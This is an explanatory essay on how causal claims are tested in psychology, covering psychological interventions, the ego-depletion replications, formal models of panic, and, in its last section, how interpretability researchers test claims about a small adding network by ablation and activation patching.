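Researchers can check whether a teenager has closed her social media accounts, but they have more trouble finding out whether loneliness makes her depressed, because loneliness is itself a state of mind. To meet Woodward's requirements, they would have to change how lonely she feels without affecting her depression by any other route. The philosopher Markus Eronen argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020) that psychologists can seldom do this, or tell whether they have done it.

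### Reaching a mental state from outside

Engineers can steer a neural network by adding a chosen direction to its activations, but nobody can directly change a single feeling in a person's mind. Psychologists have to work through what people see, hear and do. For example, an experimenter who wants people to feel that they have lost control might ask them to write about a time when events overwhelmed them. The memory may also make them anxious, distract them from the next task or make them less interested in doing it well. The manipulation would then be fat-handed, meaning that it changes other things besides its target, as exercise does when a trial uses it to study the effects of obesity.

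Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, imagine a randomised trial that tries to find out whether happiness improves health by making some people happier. Suppose the researchers use a workshop, which may also motivate people to look after themselves. Let $a$ be the number of points by which the workshop raises happiness, and $b$ the effect of each point of happiness on health. Let $c$ and $d$ be the same quantities for motivation. If the effects add up, then

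$$\text{effect of the workshop on health} = ab + cd$$

The researchers want to know $b$. If they assume that the workshop affects health only through happiness, they will divide its total effect by $a$, which gives

$$b + \frac{cd}{a}$$

With invented values of $a = 2$, $b = 0.1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 0.8$, the estimate would be 0.5, five times the true effect of happiness. Choosing at random who attends makes the two groups alike beforehand, but it does not change what the workshop does to people.

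The researchers could try to measure motivation and subtract its contribution. But they can only infer motivation and happiness from questionnaires or behaviour, and the same answer may reflect several states. They may therefore not know how fat-handed the workshop was, meaning how much it changed states other than happiness.

Eronen adds that psychological manipulations are usually soft, meaning that they influence a state without fixing its value. A sad film makes most viewers sadder, but someone who got engaged that morning may still be in a good mood at the end. This is a smaller problem, because a manipulation that only influences happiness without fixing it can still be informative if it affects health only through happiness.

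### Experiments on stimuli

*The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) exempts a large part of experimental psychology from this argument. Since Wilhelm Wundt's work in the nineteenth century, psychologists have changed pictures, sounds and other things outside the person and recorded the psychological effects. This is in principle no harder than making interventions in other sciences.

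The firm that announces a four o'clock last train can therefore learn how the announcement affects departure times, because any feelings the announcement causes are part of its effect. The firm's conclusion becomes doubtful only if it attributes the early departures to just one of the states that the announcement changed, such as the belief about the train.

Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, is more optimistic about mental causes. He applies Woodward's account of explanation to psychological states and draws many of his examples from research on perception. Eronen could accept this as an account of what the explanations mean, since Woodward doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. Perception may also be a favourable case, because what people see depends closely on a stimulus that the experimenter controls.

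### Does self-control run out?

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In a typical experiment, half the participants begin with something that takes self-control, such as resisting a plate of cookies, and the other half begin with something easier. Everyone then attempts a second task that is supposed to need self-control, such as a difficult puzzle. If the people who resisted the cookies give up sooner, the researchers conclude that they had less of the resource left.

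Hundreds of published studies seemed to support the theory. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in a commentary on *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall combining such studies and finding an effect of $d = 0.62$, where $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects and found an effect close to zero.

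Hagger and his colleagues then organised a replication in 23 laboratories, which found an effect of only 0.04. Two more large projects followed. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) reports a small but statistically significant effect, which rose to 0.16 when the researchers left out people who might have responded at random in the second task. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports an effect that chance could easily explain.

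| Replication | Laboratories | People tested | Effect ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.62 means that someone who did the hard task first will do worse than someone who did the easy one about 67 times in 100. With an effect of 0.06, the figure is about 52, close to the 50 expected by chance.

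Vohs and colleagues calculated that their results were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.3. That is evidence against the effect that psychologists had believed in, but it doesn't rule out a much smaller one. They had excluded 30 per cent of the participants under rules set in advance, mostly for making too many errors, not being native speakers or using a phone. When they put everyone back in, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. By Meehl's reasoning, such a small difference in the predicted direction is weak evidence for a limited resource.

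### What counts as self-control?

It is also unclear what the replications tested. In the 2016 project, people in the easy condition pressed a button whenever a word on the screen contained an "e". People in the hard condition had to ignore any "e" next to another vowel. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that people in the original version first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it, whereas the replication kept the complicated rules but left out the habit.

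Vohs and colleagues chose their tasks with more care. Specialists in ego depletion proposed them, and the participating laboratories rated them. In 20 laboratories, everyone spent up to seven minutes crossing out every "e" on a page, and then half of them followed a harder rule on a second page. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures, two of them impossible, without lifting the pen, and the researchers recorded how long they kept trying and how many attempts they made. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote a story about a recent trip, half of them without using the letters A and N. Everyone then guessed the answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

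Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, still objected to the tasks. They argued that crossing out every "e" for a quarter of an hour is boring and that putting up with boredom takes self-control, so the easy condition may have been depleting too. They also argued that giving up on an impossible figure may be sensible. They criticised the watermelon test most strongly. It gives full marks to answers in the middle half of those from an earlier sample, regardless of the true number of seeds, and they doubted that a test of how typical someone's guesses are measures self-control at all.

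These are reasonable objections, but they also weaken the evidence for ego depletion. Psychologists had used letter-crossing and impossible figures in many of the studies that seemed to support the theory. If these tasks don't measure self-control, those studies didn't measure it either.

Psychologists call an unobserved quantity such as self-control a construct. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. On one influential view, this requires changes in the construct to cause changes in the test result, as changes in temperature cause changes in a thermometer's reading. Changes in self-control would therefore have to cause changes in how long people keep tracing. Eronen and Bringmann complain that psychologists have never clearly defined self-control or shown that their tasks affect it. They also cite a review of a leading social psychology journal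 in which most of the articles examined gave no evidence that their measures were valid.

*Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) shows how an undefined construct can undermine a measure. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them or that they drift off the subject. A questionnaire that combines these into one score treats them as a single cause, although they may have different causes and effects, as the two kinds of cholesterol do. Eronen concludes that most psychological measures don't meet the causal requirement.

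That conclusion may be too sweeping. A score that combines three problems still depends on all of them, so it measures something, though what it measures may not have a single effect. Eronen accepts that such scores can be useful for prediction. A barometer helps people predict storms without causing them, and intelligence tests predict school results even though psychologists disagree about what intelligence is. But adjusting a barometer doesn't prevent a storm, and a score that predicts behaviour may likewise be no help in changing it.

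### Hard tasks are also annoying

Even if the large projects had found a big effect in every laboratory and everyone agreed on how to measure self-control, psychologists would still not know that a depleted resource had caused people to give up, because the first task also changes other things. Vohs and colleagues asked participants to rate some of these from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | After the hard version | After the easy version |
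|---|---|---|
| Effort and difficulty of the first task | 4.52 | 2.59 |
| Frustration | 3.81 | 2.04 |
| Fatigue | 3.29 | 2.89 |
| Motivation for the second task | 5.25 | 5.14 |

The hard versions made people much more frustrated but only slightly more tired. If those people had then done badly on the second task, frustration would have explained it at least as well as depletion.

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed another explanation, in which people who have exerted themselves become less motivated and shift their attention elsewhere. The ratings show no loss of motivation, but this is weak evidence against the proposal because there was hardly any drop in performance to explain, people may not report their motivation accurately, and the questions didn't ask about attention.

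The ratings are also an imperfect measure of what the first task did, because participants gave them only after finishing the second. Someone who had just spent 20 minutes on impossible figures might blame the earlier task for her tiredness. The timing makes it hard to interpret one of the more encouraging results for the theory, that the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. The researchers also had not assigned fatigue at random, so the people who felt it may have differed from the others in many ways.

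If self-control is a resource, tasks that use more of it should reduce performance on the next task more. Banning two letters in the writing task raised ratings of effort by about 3.1 standard deviations, while complicating the crossing-out rule raised them by 0.5. Yet performance on the next task fell by 0.01 standard deviations after the writing and 0.12 after the crossing-out, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems to count against the theory, but each first task was always followed by the same second task. As Englert and Bertrams point out, we would need to pair each first task with both second tasks to separate their effects. The watermelon questions might be insensitive to depletion.

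### When opposite effects cancel

None of these experiments would show why a particular person gave up. Random assignment makes other causes similar across groups on average, but it doesn't hold them fixed within any individual. Eronen therefore argues that findings about a population don't establish what causes what in each of its members.

Suppose Ann and Ben would spend the following times on a puzzle.

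| | After an easy task | After a hard task | Effect of the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | −10 minutes |
| Ben | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | +10 minutes |
| Average | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 |

The hard task wears Ann out, but it makes Ben determined to succeed at something. In an experiment with thousands of people, half like Ann and half like Ben, about half would stop after 5 minutes and half after 15, whichever task they started with. The average and spread of the times would be the same after either task. The researchers would see no sign that the hard task had any effect, although it had changed everybody's stopping time by ten minutes.

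A clear average effect can mislead in a similar way. If a hard task makes people give up two minutes sooner on average, everyone may be giving up two minutes sooner, or one person in five may be giving up ten minutes sooner while the rest are unaffected. The online essay *Causality and determinism in social science* makes this point about education, which may raise incomes in general even though some technology founders would have earned less if they had stayed at university.

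Researchers could learn more about Ann by testing her on many days and tossing a coin each morning to decide which task she does first. That would show the first task's average effect on her, if one day's test didn't affect the next. But impossible puzzles surely would affect later tests, because she would soon work out that they were impossible. Even a good experiment would not show why she gave up on a particular Tuesday.

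### Better measures and more manipulations

Eronen and Bringmann still see hope for psychological theories, though they doubt that putting the theories into equations would solve these problems. They recommend that psychologists spend more time defining and validating their constructs. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus studied memory as if it were one thing. Later researchers distinguished several kinds, including memory for personal experiences and memory for general knowledge, and they still revise these categories as evidence comes in. Similar work on self-control might separate resisting a temptation from persisting with a dull task.

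Better measures would help researchers see what a manipulation had changed, but only if they covered the side effects as well as the target. A manipulation check that shows only that people found a task effortful can't rule out that it also annoyed them. Even a complete set of measures wouldn't stop a fat-handed manipulation from changing more than its target, though it would help researchers choose a better manipulation or correct for the side effects.

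Researchers could also compare several manipulations that have different side effects. Bailey and colleagues discuss whether cognitive skills help people succeed later in life. A short course of mental training may affect people's careers mainly through their skills, but an extra year of school also brings new teachers and friends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training raises skills by 2 points and later earnings by 1 per cent, while the year of school raises skills by 4 points and earnings by 8 per cent. Earnings then rise by 0.5 per cent per point of skill for the training and 2 per cent per point for the school year. If a point of skill raises earnings by the same percentage in both programmes, at least one of them must also affect earnings through something other than skills.

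If the two figures had agreed, skills would have been a more plausible cause, because the side effects would have had to distort both by the same amount. Agreement is weaker evidence when the manipulations share a side effect. Resisting cookies, avoiding two letters and following a complicated rule may all be frustrating, so a hundred studies with such tasks could agree without ruling out frustration as an explanation. A better comparison might be a task that is just as frustrating but needs no self-control, such as filling in a form on a computer that keeps freezing. But keeping one's temper during that task may also take self-control, so psychologists can't choose the comparison until they have defined self-control.

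### Doing without the manipulation

Researchers can also observe mental states as they change without intervention. For example, they might ask people how happy they are several times a year and follow their health for a decade. This avoids the side effects of an intervention such as a workshop, and the study can cover changes in happiness that no experimenter could produce. But happiness changes along with many other things, so the researchers have to use statistics to separate its effects on health from theirs.

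Bailey and colleagues use sleep to illustrate the difficulty. If bad sleep makes people both unhappy and ill, researchers who ignore it will overestimate the effect of happiness on health. If unhappiness makes people sleep badly, which makes them ill, researchers who adjust for sleep will remove part of the effect they want to measure. Both may be true, and measuring sleep and happiness at the same time won't reveal how much each affects the other. Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain their whole result, which helps readers judge whether such a cause is likely. Their conclusions still depend on assumptions about what causes what, and on valid measures of happiness and sleep.

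Psychologists can also leave mental causes out of a theory at first and look for general relations between people's surroundings and what they do. Eronen and Bringmann mention reinforcement, a principle that covers both children who behave well because they get sweets and adults who keep checking their phones. Researchers can change the rewards and see what happens, so they can make definite causal claims without isolating a thought or feeling. Some of the most reliable findings in psychology are of this kind, such as the finding that people tend to prefer things they have seen before. These findings are useful even while psychologists disagree about how to explain them.

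However, a relation between surroundings and behaviour may not be enough to predict what people will do when the surroundings change in a new way. The firm might establish beyond doubt that its announcement about the four o'clock train makes people leave earlier. If the announcement works by changing what they believe about the train, it will stop working once they look up the timetable. But it might work by making them uneasy about their employer, in which case finding out that it was false could make them leave even sooner.

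## Does putting a psychological theory into equations make it precise?

Many psychologists have proposed writing theories as equations or computer programs, so that anyone can work out what would happen if a theory were true. A claim about feedback shows why this can be hard when a theory is stated only in words.

The claim that fear raises arousal (bodily changes such as a racing heart) and arousal raises fear is vague about whether fear grows or fades, although it seems to predict an upward spiral. If fear starts at 10 and each trip round the loop multiplies it by 0.8, it falls to 8, then to 6.4, and soon fades away. If each trip multiplies it by 1.2 instead, it rises to 12, then to 14.4, and passes 950 after 25 trips. Both cases fit the claim, because even when fear fades, the loop makes it last longer than it otherwise would.

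Working through the numbers also reveals a second gap in the theory. Nobody's fear grows for ever, so a theory with a multiplier above 1 has to include something that stops the growth.

### A rule for learning from surprise

Psychologists who study learning have used equations for decades. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn that one thing signals another. In a typical experiment, a rat sees a light and then gets a mild shock. After several pairings it freezes as soon as the light comes on. Let $V$ be the strength of the rat's association between a signal and the shock. On each trial, the association changes by

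$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strongest association the shock can support, and $\Sigma V$ is the sum of the associations for all the signals present. The difference between them measures how surprising the shock is. The number $\alpha$ depends on how noticeable the signal is, and $\beta$ on the shock. If $\lambda$ is 100 and $\alpha\beta$ is 0.3, the first four trials with the light go as follows.

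| Trial | Surprise ($\lambda - \Sigma V$) | Change in $V$ | $V$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +30 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | +21 | 51 |
| 3 | 49 | +14.7 | 65.7 |
| 4 | 34.3 | +10.3 | 76 |

The rat learns less each time because the shock surprises it less. After ten trials $V$ is about 97.

Now suppose a tone sounds with the light, and the same shock follows. The light already accounts for 97 of the possible 100, so the tone gains less than 1 on the first trial and never gets beyond about 1.4. If the rat had never seen the light before, the tone would have reached about 50. The psychologist Leon Kamin had found this pattern in the late 1960s and called it blocking. If rats learned simply by counting how often a signal comes before a shock, the tone would reach the same level in both cases.

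Rescorla and Wagner knew about blocking when they wrote the rule, so blocking wasn't a risky prediction in Meehl's sense. The rule also has a less obvious consequence if the rat first learns about the light and the tone separately, until each has a $V$ of 97. When they appear together, the rat expects 194 but gets a shock worth 100, so each association should fall to about 69 after one trial, even though a shock has followed the signals every time. Experimenters have found this kind of drop, which they call overexpectation.

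The rule also fails in ways that are easy to identify. If the shocks stop, $\lambda$ becomes 0, and ten trials bring $V$ from 97 down to about 3, so the rat should have almost nothing left to remember. But after a rest, rats often start freezing at the light again, which the equation can't predict because it has no term for the passage of time. The rule also implies that playing a tone many times without a shock should make no difference to later learning, because nothing surprising happens. In fact, rats are slower to learn about a tone they have often heard before. Later theories dealt with this by letting $\alpha$ change with experience.

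Eronen and Bringmann mention the rule as a theory that psychologists often keep using in light of its past successes, even though it can't explain some phenomena. This may be reasonable if psychologists know where the rule fails, as engineers do with the equation for a spring. It would be much harder to say where the verbal claim that animals learn by association fails.

Even so, the rule is less exact about behaviour than about $V$. Nobody can observe $V$, and Rescorla and Wagner assumed only that a higher $V$ goes with a stronger response. They could therefore predict that rats would freeze less at a blocked tone than at an unblocked one, but not how long they would freeze.

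### Four versions of one theory of panic

The psychologist David Clark proposed in 1986 that panic attacks arise from a vicious circle. *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice* describes a hypothetical patient whose heart starts to race in a cinema. She concludes that she is having a heart attack and that help can't reach her in time. On Clark's theory, this thought increases her arousal, which makes the danger seem greater, and so on until she has a panic attack.

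Clark stated this theory in words. Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible hands and fine calipers*, turned it into equations that describe how arousal and perceived threat change from one moment to the next. Their example for arousal is

$$A_{t+1} = A_t + \alpha(\nu T_t - A_t)$$

where $A$ is arousal, $T$ is perceived threat, $\nu$ is the strength of the effect of threat on arousal, and $\alpha$ controls how fast arousal can change. If $\nu$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5, threat is 0.6 and arousal is 0.2, arousal rises to 0.4 at the next step. If threat stays at 0.6, it then rises to 0.5.

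Clark's theory doesn't specify the shape of either effect. The effect of arousal on threat, for example, may be linear, so that each unit of arousal adds the same amount of threat. Or it may be S-shaped, so that small increases hardly matter until arousal nears a threshold, beyond which threat rises steeply. Since each of the two effects can have either shape, there are four versions of the theory. Robinaugh and colleagues simulated all four, and added a process by which the body calms itself when arousal gets high.

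In one test they raised arousal to 0.5, on a scale where perceived threat can reach at most 1. When arousal and threat each had a linear effect on the other, both stayed moderately high for the rest of the simulation. When the effect of arousal on threat was S-shaped and the reverse effect was linear, both shot up and then subsided, as they do in a panic attack. In a second test they let arousal fluctuate slightly, as it does during an ordinary day. The first version produced severe swings that never stopped. The second was calm for most of 12 simulated hours, with two sudden surges, and was the only one of the four versions to produce the pattern seen in people who have panic attacks.

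Even if we worded the theory more carefully and said that both effects are linear, hardly anyone could work out in their head that the result would be endless swings.

The same thing can happen in a theory about many people. Partners tend to resemble each other in looks, intelligence and personality. One explanation is that everyone pairs up with the most attractive person they can. This leaves open how people combine several traits into one judgement. They might count how many traits are acceptable, or measure how far a person is from their ideal across all traits at once. In simulations, partners came to resemble each other under the second rule but not under the first. Someone who stated the theory in words could easily fail to notice that they had to choose a rule.

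### How the panic model works

Robinaugh and his colleagues built the successful version into a larger model of panic disorder, a condition in which people have repeated panic attacks and come to fear them. They published it in *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders* (2024), and a supplement, *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, lists the model's main variables.

| Variable | What it stands for | What changes it |
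|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Bodily changes such as a racing heart | Threat and random disturbances raise it, and the body's regulation lowers it |
| Perceived threat | How dangerous the arousal seems | Arousal raises it and escape lowers it |
| Homeostatic feedback | The body's regulation of arousal | High arousal raises it slowly |
| Escape | Trying to get away from the danger | It rises when the threat is more than the person believes she can bear |
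| Arousal schema | The belief that arousal is dangerous | It rises after a frightening day with escape and falls after one without |
| Escape schema | The amount of threat the person believes she can bear | It falls after a frightening day with escape and rises after one without |
| Avoidance | Staying away from things that might set off an attack | The arousal schema raises it |
| Context | Whether an attack would seem especially likely or harmful here | Avoidance makes such places rarer, and escape takes the person out of them |

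In the model, a racing heart can hardly worry someone or terrify them, depending on how strongly they believe that arousal is dangerous. With the standard settings, an arousal of 0.4 moves perceived threat towards 0.002 in someone who doesn't hold this belief at all, towards 0.16 in someone who half holds it, and towards 0.95 in someone who holds it fully.

This belief changes from day to day, while an attack unfolds within minutes. Suppose the belief stands at 0.5 and a woman's perceived threat reaches 0.9 one afternoon at the cinema. If she flees, the belief moves a quarter of the way towards 0.9, to 0.6. If she stays, it falls by a tenth, to 0.45. Fleeing therefore reduces her fear that day but makes later attacks more likely. A theorist who wrote only that escape "affects" panic would leave out that these two effects have opposite signs.

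The equations also explain why attacks end. Cui, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology*, studied the three variables at the core of the model:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r_A(sT - A - H)$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = r_T\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(A - h)}} - T\right)$$

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_H(A - h_H)}} - 0.5H\right)$$

Each line gives the rate at which a variable changes, and $H$ is the body's regulation of arousal. The fractions are S-shaped curves, and $h$ is the level of arousal at which threat rises most steeply. The constants $r_A$, $r_T$ and $r_H$ set the speeds. $H$ changes much more slowly than arousal and threat, so Cui and colleagues first held it fixed and asked where the other two would settle.

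In someone who half believes that arousal is dangerous, arousal and threat can settle at either a calm level or a panic level as long as $H$ is below 0.28. A chance disturbance can then push the person from calm into panic. High arousal slowly raises $H$, and once $H$ passes 0.28 the panic level no longer exists, so arousal and threat fall back. The stronger the belief, the higher $H$ has to rise before the panic level disappears. Someone without the belief doesn't have panic attacks.

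In the 2024 article, the researchers checked the full model against five facts about panic disorder and reported that it can explain the core ones. They also described gaps in the evidence and in existing theories. For example, when they had to choose a curve for how arousal affects perceived threat, they found little evidence about how strong the effect is at different levels of arousal. They chose an S-shape because they thought people can have small rises in arousal without feeling threatened. That is plausible, but it is an assumption, and earlier theorists could not have overlooked it for so long if they had needed to write it down.

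### A matching simulation is weak evidence

In the earlier comparison, only the version with an S-shaped effect of arousal on threat and a linear effect of threat on arousal produced panic attacks. Cui and colleagues found that this doesn't show that the real effects have those shapes. Their analysis suggested that two S-shaped effects should also work, and they built a model with two S-shaped effects that does produce panic attacks. The corresponding version in the earlier comparison must have failed because of its particular settings, not the general shape of its curves.

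They found something similar in other researchers' model of suicidal thoughts. The model includes a squared term, but a simpler version without it behaved in much the same way.

A simulation that resembles real life therefore only modestly supports the exact equations behind it. This matters if researchers then use the equations for another purpose. *Improving treatments for mental disorders using computational models* uses the panic model to simulate a trial of the separate parts of cognitive behavioural therapy. Cui and colleagues warn that such results are less reliable if other equations would fit the known facts equally well.

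They recommend looking for features that all the successful versions share, which here are a loop that can settle at either calm or panic and a slower process that eventually removes the panic level. Biologists use similar models for nerve cells, which fire and then return to rest. A claim about these features is less detailed than a set of equations, but it still implies that there is a threshold of arousal, below which a disturbance fades and above which it grows into an attack before subsiding. If fear always increased in proportion to the disturbance, with no threshold, that would count against the claim whichever curves were used in the equations.

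### Clear equations with unclear terms

Eronen and Bringmann doubt that mathematical theories alone will bring much progress in psychology. In their view, equations don't make measures more valid or make it easier to change one mental state at a time, and they don't supply the well-established findings a theory needs to explain.

One of their examples is memetics, which treats ideas, habits and tunes as "memes" that spread by copying, somewhat as genes do. Models of this kind can have a clear mathematical structure. For instance, let $p$ be the share of people who have a given meme, and suppose that

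$$\Delta p = r\,p(1 - p)$$

gives the increase each week. If $r$ is 0.5 and 10 per cent of people have the meme, then 14.5 per cent will have it a week later. But suppose the meme is a joke. Some people repeat it word for word, others remember only the punchline, and others tell a different joke with the same idea. The equation doesn't settle whether all of these people have the same meme. Until somebody does, two researchers can count the same people and get different values of $p$, and the calculation to one decimal place is worth very little.

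"Perceived threat" in the panic model is better defined than "meme", but it is still hard to measure. *The Weight of Cognitions in Panic* describes an experiment that used anxiety-inducing word pairs to test whether catastrophic thoughts cause panic attacks, and found no support for the idea. The article notes that the experiment relied on self-reports and didn't measure bodily symptoms continuously. It adds that theories of this kind can seem impossible to refute because catastrophic thoughts are so hard to measure. Clark's defenders could still say that the word pairs never produced the right kind of thought, and replacing "catastrophic thought" with $T$ would not rule out that reply.

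Eronen and Bringmann also point out that a theory can be very successful without mathematics. Darwin stated his theory of evolution in words, and biologists explained in words how nerve cells pass signals to each other. Eronen and Bringmann would not object to formal theories if "formal" only meant clear and explicit. They praise the panic model because it deals with one disorder about which the facts are well established, and because its main concepts are carefully defined.

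Oude Maatman goes further and argues that formal modelling is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the problem of underdetermination. The simulated couples illustrate this problem, because partners end up similar in attractiveness whether everyone seeks the most attractive partner available or one who matches their own attractiveness. Both theories were written as computer programs, but the similarity alone wasn't enough to show which was correct.

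Equations also don't remove the auxiliary assumptions that Meehl described, such as those about measurement. The choice of measure depends on what a term means. The hormone cortisol may measure stress well if stress is a state of the body, but less well if stress is a feeling. Psychologists have to argue in words about what a term means, and Oude Maatman thinks formal modelling could make matters worse if it led them to neglect such arguments.

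### Precise and wrong

Robinaugh and colleagues complain that Meehl told psychologists to make risky predictions without giving them tools for building theories that could make such predictions. They think the best way to get a good formal theory is to start with a bad one and revise it. The version of Clark's theory with two linear effects was definite enough for them to see that it was wrong about panic attacks and had to be changed. The verbal theory had seemed to explain panic attacks for decades, although nobody had shown that attacks would follow from it.

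They can also partly address the problem of measurement by simulating the measurement itself. Suppose a patient is asked on her phone once an hour how afraid she is, and her attacks last ten minutes. Only about one attack in six will coincide with a question. If the researchers simulate the questions as well as the attacks, they can work out how many attacks the phone should record if the theory is true, and compare that number with the real records. They still have to assume that her answers reflect her fear, but a critic can change that assumption in the simulation and see how much difference it makes.

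This is a good defence of modelling, though anyone who makes it concedes most of what Eronen and Bringmann say. A simulation can show what follows from a theory, but only an experiment on people can show that they have anything corresponding to $T$, or that changing it would change their arousal.

How much equations help also depends on the theory. If a theory says only that lost sleep makes people leave work early, we can derive its prediction without a computer, and psychologists would do better to spend their time measuring sleep. Equations help much more when causes feed back on each other or work at different speeds, as they do in panic, because the result is hard to predict by intuition.

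### Exact predictions without a theory

A model can also predict well without explaining what it predicts. Cui and colleagues cite the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that a model can be designed for generality, realism or precision. They think it is hard to achieve all three at once, and suggest that psychologists start with simple models of general mechanisms. They point researchers who mainly want precise predictions to machine learning models, such as neural networks.

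Good predictions don't guarantee a correct account of causes. Ptolemy's model put the earth at the centre and had the planets move on circles whose centres moved along larger circles. Eronen and Bringmann note that the model survived for centuries partly because astronomers found it extremely difficult to devise another that fitted the planets' movements equally well.

Unlike Ptolemy's astronomy, a neural network can predict events without describing the process that produces them. Suppose that a company trains one on heart-rate records from a million smartwatches, and that it predicts nine in ten panic attacks ten minutes ahead. That would be very useful to someone about to drive on a motorway. But her doctor may want to know whether a drug that slows the heart would prevent the attacks. If a racing heart makes people feel threatened, as Clark believed, the drug should help. If people feel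 threatened first and the racing heart is a side effect, the drug may do nothing. The network could predict attacks equally well in either case, because a racing heart comes before the attack in both.

The company could run a trial of the drug and add the results to the training data. The network might then predict the effect of that drug, but the results would be little help in predicting the effect of therapy that changes what patients believe about their hearts. The panic model does predict the effect of therapy, although the prediction may be wrong.

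The network is just as mathematical as the panic model, but Robinaugh and colleagues decided what each variable in their model stands for before they ran it. Nobody assigned meanings to the network's activations, so the company's engineers would have to find out by experiment whether any activation corresponds to fear.

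## How is a claim about a neural network's workings made testable?

Suppose an engineer studies a small neural network that takes in three numbers and always outputs their correct sum. She reports that "this part of the network adds the first two numbers". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability aim to produce reports like hers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

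Her claim is vague as it stands. "This part" could be a single activation or half the network, and it is unclear whether the network uses the result of the addition. The correct outputs don't show that her claim is true, because the network would produce the same ones if it added the last two numbers first. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), most studies in the field evaluated their explanations by ad hoc methods and often didn't define the units whose causal role they discussed.

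Suppose the network has three units between its input and its output, L1, L2 and L3, each holding one activation. The engineer could say: "For whole numbers from 0 to 9, L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, and the network adds the third number to it to produce the output." This version specifies the unit, the range of inputs, the quantity it holds and what the network does with that quantity. It also implies what should happen if somebody changes L3's activation.

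### Removing an activation or replacing it

She might start by recording L3 on many inputs to see whether it rises and falls with the sum of the first two numbers. If it doesn't, that counts against her claim. Even if it does, L3 may have no effect on the output.

To find out, she can ablate L3, which means removing its contribution, and see what changes. The crudest method sets the activation to zero. If her claim is right, doing this on the input (1, 2, 3) will reduce the output from 6 to 3. But the output would also fall to 3 if L3 held only the third number, so this result wouldn't show which quantity L3 holds.

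Setting a unit to zero can also be misleading. Suppose a unit is at 100 for every input, and the output step subtracts 100 to compensate. Setting the unit to zero would change the output by 100, although the unit carries no information about the three numbers. Researchers can avoid this by setting the unit to its average value instead, which is called mean ablation. But a unit that is always either −1 or +1 may average 0, a value that the rest of the network never normally receives.

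Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on another input. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends choosing that other input at random to test a claim that a unit doesn't matter. The replacement is then a value that the unit really takes, but it is unrelated to the current input. If the network still performs as well as before, the unit was probably not supplying information that the task needs.

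### Swapping one sum for another

Patching can also test what a unit holds, if we choose the other input deliberately. The engineer runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but gives L3 the value it had on (4, 5, 6). If L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now contains 9 instead of 3. The third number is still 3, so the output should be 12.

An output of 6 would count against her claim, because the swap would have made no difference. An output of 12 supports her claim, but less strongly than it seems to. The table shows what to expect if L3 held something else and the other units supplied the rest of the sum.

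| What L3 holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) with L3 from (4, 5, 6) | Output for (1, 2, 3) with L3 from (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of the first and third numbers | 12 | 11 |
| First number only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The first swap can't distinguish her claim from two obvious rivals, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). The second swap does distinguish them, so by Meehl's reasoning a success with it supports her claim more strongly.

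This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces it with a similar adding network. The researcher writes down a simple causal model, here with one variable for the sum of the first two numbers and another for the third number. She then makes the same swap in the model and the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. If they agree for all inputs, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it correctly predicts what the network does when someone changes the matching parts of both. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory of the goals of mechanistic interpretability.

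The claim could still be true if L3 held 18 instead of the sum itself, 9, as long as the output step halved it. It is about the part L3 plays in the calculation, so the engineer has to test it by changing L3, not just by reading it.

Researchers summarise many such swaps in one score, called interchange intervention accuracy. Let $b$ be the input on which they run the network and $s$ the input from which they take the new value. Let $N(b, s)$ be the network's output after the swap, and $H(b, s)$ the simple model's output after the same swap. For $n$ pairs of inputs,

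$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs for which } N(b, s) = H(b, s)}{n}$$

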